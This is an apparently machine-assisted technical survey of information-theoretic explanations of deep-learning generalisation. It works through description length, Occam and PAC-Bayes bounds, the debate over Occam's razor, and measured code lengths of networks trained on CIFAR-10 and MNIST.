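# Strengths and limits of information-theoretic accounts of generalisation

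## What is to be explained, and the quantities used to explain it

A machine-learning model generalises when it does well on data it was not trained on. Information-theoretic accounts try to explain generalisation by counting bits: the bits needed to describe the model, the bits its weights hold about the training data, or the bits its internal layers keep about each input. The tools come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, and from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The accounts share the intuition that finding a real regularity in the data lets a learner describe the data more briefly than it could by only storing them.

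### The generalisation gap

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing image classifiers, contains 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A learning algorithm receives 50,000 of them with their labels and returns a model, which is a function from pictures to labels. The model's training error is the share of those 50,000 pictures that it labels wrongly. Its error on unseen data is the probability that it mislabels a new picture from the same source. Researchers can't compute that probability because they don't have access to the full source, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the share of the 10,000 pictures withheld from training that the model labels wrongly.

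The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on unseen data from the same source and its error on its training data. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. If about 10% of the pictures in training and in testing show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong about 90% of the time on both, and its gap is close to zero. The definition covers only fresh draws from the same distribution, so it leaves out, for example, pictures from a different kind of camera.

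Statistical learning theory, the classical account, bounds the gap using the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the class has low capacity and the sample is large enough, then with high probability training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once, and therefore for whichever model the algorithm picks.

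### One network, two sets of labels

This explanation fails for neural networks, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed clearly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained a version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again with the same optimiser settings.

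| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 points |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 points |

Guessing gives 10%, so the network trained on random labels had learned nothing it could use on a new picture, yet it fitted its training set perfectly. Training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million pictures with random labels from 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the gap grew steadily with the share corrupted.

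The two runs used the same architecture, size and optimiser, but the gap differed by 76 points. Any quantity that depends only on those things, such as capacity, has the same value for both runs and cannot explain the difference. "Effective" capacity, which counts only the part of the nominal class that training can reach, does not explain it either. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if that part were small and simple, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels, but they did fit them.

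The experiment shows that an explanation of generalisation has to use something that differs between the two runs. It does not refute the classical theorems, which give a guarantee when capacity is low but do not cover a high-capacity class that happens to suit its data.

The amount of information in a network's weights, measured in bits, is a candidate for explaining generalisation. A random label from ten classes carries about 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all must hold at least that much information about them in its weights, because the images don't help predict them. True labels don't require the weights to hold this much, because much of each label can be predicted from the image. The network's 1.65 million 32-bit weights can hold about 53 million bits, which is enough for either set of labels. Information-theoretic accounts concern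 how much of that capacity training uses.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three of the quantities concern random sources. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the *entropy* of a source is the average of this over its outcomes:

$$H(X)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads one time in five has less, about 0.72 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. Entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of bits per toss needed to send the outcomes to someone else, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in their review of Shannon's theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

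*Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the price of using the wrong code. Someone who takes the one-in-five coin for a fair one spends a whole bit on each toss, 0.28 bits more than necessary, and those 0.28 bits are the divergence of the true distribution from the assumed one. In general

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

where $Q$ generates the outcomes and $P$ is the distribution behind the code. The order matters: a code for the one-in-five coin wastes 0.32 bits per toss on a fair one. In theories of generalisation, $P$ is usually a prior over models, fixed before the training data arrive, and $Q$ is the distribution over models after training. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, read the divergence between them as a description cost. Naming one particular model drawn from $Q$ takes more bits,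 but if any model from $Q$ will do, the sender gets some bits back from not caring which.

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$. If a fair random bit travels down a line that flips it one time in five, the receiver is left with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the received bit carries 0.28 bits about the original. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

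### Codes as probabilities

A *prefix-free code* is one in which no codeword begins another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives a small case: code the letters a, b and c as 0, 10 and 11. Change the codeword for c to 01 and the code breaks, since 010 could then mean "ab" or "ca". The *Kraft inequality* fixes which lengths are possible. A prefix-free code with lengths $L(x)$ exists if and only if

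$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}\le 1.$$

A binary prefix-free code can have codewords of lengths 1, 2 and 2, because ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, the maximum allowed. No such code has lengths 1, 1 and 2, because ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

A length of $L$ bits in that sum corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$. Conversely, any probability distribution gives a code, up to rounding. Choosing a code for models is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior over them. For example, a model with a 20-bit code has a prior probability of about one in a million. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to turn a measure of complexity into a prior.

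### What compresses

Entropy is a property of a source, so it does not distinguish between the strings that source produces. A fair coin produces every string of 10,000 bits with the same tiny probability, however orderly the string looks. *Kolmogorov complexity* is defined for a single string, as the length of the shortest program that prints the string and halts on a fixed universal computer. Changing the computer or programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The constant matters less for long strings than for short ones. No program can find the shortest program in every case, so practical work uses weaker codes that can be computed.

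The usual code is the *two-part code* of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which first states a model $H$ and then states the data $D$ with the model's help. The principle picks the model that minimises the total length, $L(H)+L(D\mid H)$. If the data are points on a graph, the model might be a polynomial. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits. The total is usually smallest for a degree somewhere in between.

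Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits: 0001 repeated 2,500 times, the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses, and a string with about four zeros for every one. The simple two-part code used below records the number of ones in 14 bits, then encodes the string with a code suited to that proportion of ones. The figures are simple calculations that count each character of a program as eight bits.

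| String | Two-part code | Short program |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 repeated | about 8,100 bits | about 350 bits |
| Fair coin tosses | about 10,000 bits | about 10,000 bits, plus a print command |
| One-fifth ones | about 7,200 bits | about 7,200 bits, plus a decoder |

In the repeated string, the two-part code detects only that zeros outnumber ones and misses the repetition, so its 8,100 bits reflect the code's limitations more than the string's structure. Any measured description length is an upper limit on the shortest one. A failure to compress may only mean that the code was designed to detect a different regularity from the one present.

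The coin tosses almost certainly cannot be compressed by much. There are $2^{n}$ strings of length $n$ but far fewer short descriptions, so any fixed code can shorten at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the strings by more than $k$ bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on coin tosses is therefore below one in a million. The code must be fixed before the string is seen, because someone who has seen the string can invent a code that writes it as "1". The same requirement applies to priors over models.

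### Three things called compression

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) summarises the information-theoretic view as the idea that learning compresses a dataset into a model's parameters or hidden representations, and that successful compression leads to good generalisation. This summary covers at least three different quantities. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature for leaving the relationship between them unclear.

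- The **description length of the weights** is the number of bits a stated code needs to specify a trained network. It belongs to one network and one code.
- The **information the weights hold about the training set**, $I(S;W)$, is the mutual information between the training set $S$ and the weights $W$ that the algorithm returns. It is an average over all the training sets that might have come up, so it belongs to an algorithm and a data source. A single network has no value of $I(S;W)$.
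- The **information a hidden layer holds about the input**, $I(X;Z)$, concerns an input $X$ and the layer's response $Z$ to it. It belongs to one layer and a distribution of inputs.

Weights can have a long description without holding much information about the training set. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same million arbitrary weights, writing them out number by number takes millions of bits, yet they hold no information about the training set. A short average description does guarantee low information when weights take discrete values, because $I(S;W)$ cannot exceed their average description length. But that average is taken over training sets, so one small file on disk does not show that it is short.

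A hidden layer's mutual information with the input, $I(X;Z)$, can be low even when the network has memorised its training set. A layer that outputs only one of ten labels holds at most 3.32 bits about any picture, whether or not the network found the label in a memorised table of the training set. Such a table would be stored in the weights, which $I(X;Z)$ does not measure. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier example, an encoder that memorises its training labels and still appears compressive by the usual test.

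The quantities also differ in how well they track generalisation in experiments. Yang and colleagues compared how well different quantities rank 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by their gap in classification error. An estimate of the description length of the weights, computed from the training run, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the gap, compared with 0.74 for information about the input, averaged over layers, and only 0.31 for information in the weights about the training set. They suggest that the last figure may be low because of the estimator, which relies on a rough approximation in a very high-dimensional space. Either way, a good result for one quantity does not justify claiming the same for another.

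### Attractions, complaints and the word "exact"

Information-theoretic accounts are attractive because their quantities have exact definitions, whereas rival explanations often appeal to a "simplicity" that nobody has defined precisely, and because their theorems apply to any model class, with no special provision for neural networks. But Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the same hypothesis can be short under one encoding and long under another, so the choice of code would be arbitrary even though the definition is exact. The theorems' generality is also of little use if they give uninformative numbers for the networks people train.

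Information-theoretic accounts of generalisation face two objections. The first is that their quantities are hard to compute. Mutual information is difficult to estimate for millions of weights, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the length of a discrete program is easy to read off, but it is less clear how to measure the complexity of the function a network computes. The second is that the accounts do not prescribe an architecture. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* finds the compression picture likely to hold in some form, but leaves open how architecture and training interact to produce compression. Whether these difficulties are permanent is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one quantity to another.

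The word "exact" causes much confusion in this area because it can mean four things. A quantity may be *exactly defined*, as Kolmogorov complexity is once the universal computer is fixed. It may be *exactly computable*, as the size of a compressed file of weights is, though Kolmogorov complexity in general is not. A theorem may give an *exact formula for the gap*, an equation with the gap on one side and an information quantity on the other. Or it may give an *upper bound*, which the true value cannot exceed (often with a small stated probability of failure).

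The Inception network trained on true labels had a test error of 14.25%. An upper bound of 60% on that error would be correct, but at more than four times the actual value it would be too loose to be a useful estimate of the network's performance. A bound of 90% would be vacuous, since random guessing among ten classes achieves that.

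## How a short description limits test error

The *Occam bound* is an upper limit on a model's error on unseen data, calculated from the model's training error, its description length and the number of training examples. It is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. The proof extends a standard inequality about one model to all models at once. Most disagreements about what the bound shows concern how that extension works.

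### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes down a classifier $h$ before seeing any data and then tries it on $n$ examples drawn independently from the source. It gets each example wrong with probability $R(h)$, its error on unseen data, so counting its mistakes is like counting the heads of a biased coin. Write $\hat R(h)$ for the share of the $n$ examples that it gets wrong. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that this share comes out much too low:

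$$\Pr\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the chance that the observed share understates the true error by a full percentage point is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of error of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, which is 0.7 percentage points when $\delta$ is 0.01. The same bound applies to a test set, because its examples play no part in choosing the network. CIFAR-10 withholds 10,000 pictures from training, so with 99% probability the test error understates the true error by less than about 1.5 points.

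The inequality does not apply to the training error of a trained model, because the algorithm chose that model using the same examples. If 1,000 classifiers each guess between two labels at random on ten examples, every one has a true error of 50%, but there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. In that case, an algorithm that keeps the best performer will have a training error of zero, although the model it keeps still has a true error of 50%.

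### Dividing up the probability of failure

The *union bound* corrects for this selection. This is the rule that the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With a million candidate models, if each is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/10^6$, the chance that Hoeffding's inequality fails for any of them is at most $\delta$. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. In the example above, going from one model to a million raises the margin from 0.7 points to 1.4.

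Equal shares don't work for an infinite collection of models, since each share would be zero. A prefix-free code provides unequal shares that still add up:

1. Fix a prefix-free code for models before seeing the data, and let $L(h)$ be the length in bits of the codeword for $h$.
2. Allow model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$.
3. Put that probability into Hoeffding's inequality in place of $\delta$. Since $\ln\big(2^{L(h)}/\delta\big)=L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)$, the margin for $h$ grows with its description length.
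4. Add up the failure probabilities. By the Kraft inequality, the total is at most $\delta$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, therefore, every model satisfies

$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root is the *gap term*, because it limits the generalisation gap. The inequality holds for all models at once, so it holds for whichever model the training algorithm returns, however the algorithm found it.

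*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses the same method to derive a different limit for a model with no training errors. A model with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Dividing up $\delta$ as before gives $R(h)\le\big(L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)\big)/n$. This limit has no square root, so it is much lower than the previous one when the description is short.

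### The numbers for 50,000 examples

The table applies both formulas to a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, with $\delta=0.01$.

| Description length | Gap term | Limit on error if there are no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 350 bits | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 117,000 bits | 0.90 | above 1 |
| 166,000 bits | 1.07 | above 1 |
| 32,000,000 bits | 14.9 | above 1 |

The last row is a network with one million weights, written out at 32 bits each. Its gap term is near 15, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. A description of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, gives a loose guarantee. If a network with a description of that length has 5% training error, its true error is at most about 29%. Reducing the gap term to five percentage points requires a description of about 350 bits, the length of 44 characters of plain text. Because of the square root, halving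 the gap term requires a description about a quarter as long, or four times as much data.

At 3.32 bits per random label, an 8,000-bit model can memorise about 2,400 of the 50,000 labels. If it also gets most of the others right, it must be using some regularity that connects pictures to labels. The row for 166,000 bits shows the fewest bits a network needs to reproduce 50,000 random labels. Such a network is wrong about 90% of the time on new pictures, so its gap term must be at least 0.9, and it is 1.07.

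Requiring more confidence weakens the bound only slightly. Reducing $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million has the same effect as adding about 13 bits to the description. Turning an ordinary computer file into a prefix-free codeword also adds a small number of bits, because the decoder has to know where the file ends. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, allow 72 bits for stating the length. Lotfi and colleagues use a scheme that would add about 26 bits to an 8,000-bit file.

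### Why the architecture does not enter

The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the code is fixed before anyone sees them. It does not involve layers, weights or optimisers, so the bound applies equally to decision trees, lookup tables and neural networks. Zhou and colleagues describe their version as largely agnostic to architecture. The same argument covers fully connected and convolutional networks, which some earlier approaches had to analyse separately.

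The decoder can be any size, provided it is fixed before the training data are seen. It can contain the architecture, the random starting weights and the decompression program, and $L(h)$ then counts only the additional information needed to specify the trained network. A decoder that contained the training labels would invalidate the proof.

For the same reason, the theorem gives no way to predict which architectures will have short descriptions after training. Researchers have to find that out by compressing actual networks.

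### Randomised models: the PAC-Bayes bound

A code that specifies one exact setting of a network's weights spends bits on distinctions that often don't matter. The PAC-Bayes bound, which David McAllester introduced, avoids this expense by bounding the average error of models drawn from a distribution $Q$. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct": the bound holds with high probability, and up to a margin. In the form that Lotfi and colleagues give, but with the divergence in bits, the bound states that for any prior $P$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$ at once,

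$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{D(Q\,\|\,P)\ln 2+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}.$$

The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the distance between the true error and the training error of $h$. For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality implies that $e^{(2n-1)\Delta(h)^2}$ has an expected value of at most $4n$. Its average over the prior therefore also has an expected value of at most $4n$, so the probability that this average exceeds $4n/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. A general inequality about divergence bounds the average of any function $f$ under $Q$ by $\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}[e^{f}]$ plus the divergence of $Q$ from $P$. Taking $f=(2n-1)\Delta^2$ and rearranging gives the bound.

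If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is that model's code length, and the result is almost exactly the Occam bound. Suppose instead that 3,000 of the 8,000 bits in a network's description could take any value without affecting its accuracy. If those bits are random under $Q$, the divergence falls to 5,000 bits and the gap term falls from 0.24 to 0.19. The guarantee then covers only the average over $Q$, and a particular network drawn from $Q$ may be worse.

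McAllester's version is the easiest to read, but it is not the tightest. Zhou and colleagues use a variant by Olivier Catoni, which they note is significantly tighter when the divergence is large compared with $n$. Lotfi and colleagues use the same variant.

### A fixed test set: the PAC-MDL bound

Both bounds so far concern error on the whole source. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) instead starts from a communication game in which two people have the same inputs, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Blum and Langford point out that the standard bounds, including those based on PAC-Bayes and on the capacity of a model class, all relate to this number of bits.

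Yang and colleagues restate the theorem as follows. Draw $n+m$ labelled examples and split them at random into $n$ for training and $m$ for testing. A description is a string of $L$ bits which, together with all the inputs, determines a label for every example. Suppose that these labels include $a$ mistakes in the training set and $b$ in the test set. A random split deals out the $a+b$ mistakes like cards, and the chance that at least $b$ of them land in the test set is

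$$\text{Bucket}(a,b)=\sum_{t=b}^{a+b}\binom{m}{t}\binom{n}{a+b-t}\bigg/\binom{n+m}{a+b}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every description makes few enough test mistakes that this chance is at least $\delta\,2^{-L}$. This follows from the union bound again, applied to the random split instead of random draws from a source.

With equal halves, the chance that all $b$ mistakes land in the test half, leaving none in the training half, is at most $2^{-b}$, so $b$ can be at most $L+\log_2(1/\delta)$. Each extra bit of description allows at most one more test mistake. With 50,000 examples in each half and an 8,000-bit description, the limit is about 8,000 test mistakes, or 16%.

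Here the description only has to specify the labels, so two networks that label every example the same way can share one description, even if their weights are very different. The code may also depend on the unlabelled inputs, as long as it is fixed before the examples are split into training and test sets. But the guarantee then covers only that particular test set.

### What does not follow

A short description is sufficient for a small gap between training and test error, but it is not necessary. One counterexample is a table that assigns a random label to every possible picture, drawn up before any data arrive. No code can describe such tables briefly on average, because their entries have no pattern. But the table is a single fixed model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. It is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test data, so its gap is close to zero. Some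 more useful models may also be examples, such as networks that fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well (*benign overfitting*).

The bound implies that a model with a large gap between training and test error probably has a long description. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result about training algorithms. If an algorithm overfits by a certain amount on average, then the entropy of the classifier it returns, taken over random training sets, must be at least a certain size, so no code can give its classifiers short descriptions on average. A long description alone does not indicate whether the gap is large or small.

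Choosing the code after seeing the data invalidates the first step of the proof, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model fixed in advance. For example, someone could invent a code that assigns the single digit 1 to the network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels. The formula would then limit the network's test error to 0.7%, although its actual test error is about 90%. Researchers may try several codes if they fix them all beforehand and count the bits needed to specify which one they chose. Picking the best of 1,000 codes adds about 10 bits.

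Researchers may also use part of the training data to choose the prior and compute the bound on the rest. This is valid, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that it explains little, because the bound then accounts only for how much the model changes after the prior is set and doesn't explain any good performance the prior already has. They found that simply checking such a prior on the remaining data gave guarantees at least as good as earlier published bounds of this kind.

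The bound does not imply that short models fit well. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a very short description but is nearly always wrong. Whether any short model has a low training error depends on the data. The theorem does not assume that the source is simple, and it holds even when the labels are random, in which case every short model will almost certainly have a high training error.

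### What the bound justifies

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in the late 1990s that people confuse two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted the first, which recommends simpler models because simplicity is desirable in itself. He rejected the second, which claims that if two models have the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have lower error on new data. His general reason was the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that for every domain where the simpler model is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is. His more specific objection to Occam-type bounds was that they guarantee only that if someone picks a small set of models before looking at the data, and one of them happens to fit, it will probably fit new data too. They don't help in choosing the set.

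*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) reports a similar observation that Judea Pearl made in 1978. Pearl had linked the simplicity of models to their credibility, but then noted that simplicity was incidental to the analysis, because any other set with the same number of models would have given identical results. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later derived a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complex models. A code can likewise give its shortest codewords to the most complex models, and the bound will then be tightest for those models. A short codeword shows that the code's author singled out the model in advance, but whether the model is also simple in the ordinary sense depends on the code chosen.

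The philosopher Sterkenburg accepts Domingos's points and still defends a version of the razor. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a justification that holds for every source, but leave room for one relative to the assumptions with which a learner starts. His "core argument" measures the capacity of a class of models by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A central theorem of statistical learning theory states that training error reliably tracks true error across a whole class, for every possible source, if and only if this dimension is finite. The lower it is, the stronger the guarantee. So anyone who wants the guarantee has to express their assumptions as a class that is as simple as they can make it. Their knowledge of the problem limits how simple the class can be, since the simplest class of all contains a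 single model and leaves nothing to learn.

Domingos and Sterkenburg disagree more about what counts as a justification than about the mathematics. Domingos is right that the Occam bound does not imply that a simple model is more likely to be accurate than a complex one with the same training error. Sterkenburg's argument does not support that claim either, because it recommends simple classes of models, not simple individual models. It is also of little direct use for deep networks, whose classes can fit random labels.

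For such large classes, Sterkenburg (2026) describes a method that divides the class into a sequence of simpler ones, gives each a weight, and minimises training error plus a penalty. The class of all polynomial curves, for instance, has infinite VC dimension but can be divided by degree. The penalty grows with a class's capacity and shrinks as its weight increases. If every class in the sequence contains just one model, only the weights matter, and the method amounts to minimising the right-hand side of the Occam bound. In Sterkenburg's view, the weights then express which models the learner favoured beforehand, not a preference for simplicity, because a model's description length depends on the language used to describe it.

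Another objection is that this reasoning is circular. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular background facts, so preferring simple curves works only where the domain produces them. Sterkenburg answers that a strategy can be clever without being a claim about the world. With enough data, his penalised method approaches the best possible error for any suitable way of dividing up the models, even if the best classifier is not in a simple class. Minimising training error alone does not guarantee this when the range of possible inputs is continuous. He concedes that the guarantee is weak, since approaching the best error may take arbitrarily long, and he relies more on error limits that hold at a given sample size. For these he proves that minimising training error alone is not enough, but he has no proof that every successful method must trade fit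 for simplicity. He names cross-validation, which selects models by their performance on held-out data, as a possible exception.

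## How the description length of a trained network is measured

The Occam bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the trained network, and an inefficient code makes the bound useless. Researchers measure this with a communication game like the one in the PAC-MDL bound, in which a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the pictures. Here the sender uses a network to shorten the message. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared codes this way on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits.

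Any network that outputs probabilities gives a code for labels, in which a label that the network assigns probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The total over the training set is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are usually trained to minimise. Without a network, the sender can use the uniform code, which treats all ten classes as equally likely and takes 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. A network compresses the labels only if the cross-entropy total plus the bits needed to describe the network is less than the length of the uniform code.

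### Sending the weights

In the simplest code, the sender and receiver share only the architecture and a number format. The sender transmits every weight as a 32-bit number, then the labels, encoded with the trained network's probabilities. The number of bits used for the weights is an upper limit on the description length of that exact network, but a very loose one. A million weights take about 200 times as many bits as sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a network.

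Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation stores the rest with fewer bits each. If the sender and receiver also share the storage format, the compressed size is an upper bound on the description length of the altered network, whose predictions may differ slightly from the original's. In the published examples that Blier and Ollivier collected, the compressed weights still took over 400,000 bits for MNIST and over 14 million for CIFAR-10. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues report in *Requential Coding* (2026) that the best quantisation methods for large language models reach four bits per weight or less with a minor loss of performance.

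Qiu and colleagues point out that a code that stores a network's weights one by one can be much longer than necessary. A network with billions of weights, trained on a handful of examples from a random start, must have a short description, because a receiver with the same starting weights could repeat the training from those examples. But its weights are typically neither sparse nor otherwise simple, so storing them one by one still takes billions of bits. Training only within a small random subspace of the weights avoids part of this excess length, and the next section covers the resulting bounds.

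### The variational code and bits-back

The *variational code* avoids encoding the weights more precisely than necessary. It relies on the *bits-back argument*, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) traces to 1993 work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp.

Suppose a network has a single weight with 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under the prior, so specifying one takes 10 bits. Suppose also that 64 of these values fit the labels equally well. The sender also has an unrelated message to send, and she uses its next six bits to pick one of the 64. She sends the chosen value in 10 bits and then the labels. The receiver now has the pictures and the labels, so he can repeat her fitting procedure and find the same 64 values. From the value she picked, he recovers the six bits of the other message, so the weight's net description length is four bits.

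In general, the sender and receiver share the pictures, the architecture and a prior $P$ over weights. The sender fits a distribution $Q$ to the labels, draws weights $w$ from it and gets back the random bits used in the draw. The net cost of the whole transmission is

$$L_{\text{var}}=D(Q\,\|\,P)+\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_i\mid x_i)}\Big].$$

The first term is the divergence that appears in the PAC-Bayes bound. Gradient descent can minimise the whole expression directly. Its value can't fall below the length of the exact Bayesian code, which averages the predictions of all possible networks and is infeasible to compute. The excess over that length is the divergence of $Q$ from the exact Bayesian posterior.

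Blier and Ollivier tested variational coding on MNIST with a network that can memorise random labels under ordinary training. With true labels, the total description length fell below the length of a uniform code, and about half of that total was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. Memorising a random label takes at least as many bits in the weights as it saves on the label, so minimising the total does not lead to memorisation.

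### The prequential code

The *prequential code* is based on an approach to statistics that Philip Dawid proposed in 1984. The sender and receiver share the pictures, the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and a random seed, so both can train identical networks on identical data without transmitting weights.

1. The sender encodes the first few labels with the uniform code.
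2. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with that network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes them.
4. Both sides train again on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

If $w_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and the blocks contain one label each, the total is

$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_{w_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

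An example small enough to work by hand has eight pictures, four taken indoors and four outdoors. Each shows a cat or a truck, and all the indoor pictures show cats. The learner counts cats and trucks separately for indoor and outdoor pictures, starting each count at one, and gives each label a probability proportional to its count.

| Indoor picture | Label | Probability given to that label | Cost in bits |
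|---|---|---|---|
| First | cat | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Second | cat | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Third | cat | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Fourth | cat | 4/5 | 0.32 |

The four labels take 2.32 bits to encode. If the outdoor pictures all show trucks, their labels take the same number, and the total is 4.64 bits against 8 for the uniform code. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) distinguishes a Bayesian mixture, which averages over the possible parameter values, from a plug-in rule that uses only the best-fitting value. The learner in the table is a Bayesian mixture. A plug-in rule, which lacks the extra one in each count, would give "cat" a probability of 1 after one indoor cat, and an indoor truck would then need infinitely many bits.

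### Blier and Ollivier's surprise

The table gives the shortest description lengths that Blier and Ollivier found or collected, in thousands of bits, and the test accuracy of the networks. For the two codes that store weights, the lengths understate the total because they exclude the bits needed to encode the labels.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
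| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 | 66.5% or 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was a fifth or a sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST (the paper gives two sets of variational figures) and half as long on CIFAR-10. This was unexpected, because variational training explicitly minimises its code length, whereas the networks used for the prequential code were trained in the ordinary way. The networks that gave the shortest variational codes were also small, and on CIFAR-10 they were much less accurate.

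Classical theory did not predict this difference. For well-behaved models with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes are all about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits longer than the unavoidable entropy of the labels. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, that would be 7.8 million bits, far above the 45,300 that Blier and Ollivier measured. Deep networks violate the formula's assumptions, and the local learning coefficient, which a later section covers, is one attempt to replace $d$ with a more realistic quantity.

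Blier and Ollivier did not know why the variational code did badly. The optimisation may have been imperfect, the distributions they used for $Q$, which treat the weights as independent of each other, may have been too crude, or the exact Bayesian code might itself be long. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since several priors gave similar results. Their result does not show that variational codes do badly in general, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that for transformer encoders, a type of network used for text, some family of variational codes is optimal in the limit.

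The prequential code also has a weakness, because a large network trained on very few examples can predict worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. Letting the sender switch between networks as the data accumulate cut the total from 45,300 bits to 34,600, with the same final accuracy. Switching only between earlier and later stopping points in one network's training cut it to 34,900.

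### Separating the model from the data

After receiving the last label, the receiver has the complete training set and can train the final network. The message therefore describes both the labels and the network, so its length is an upper bound on the network's description length, given the pictures. This bound is loose because the message also specifies every label exactly.

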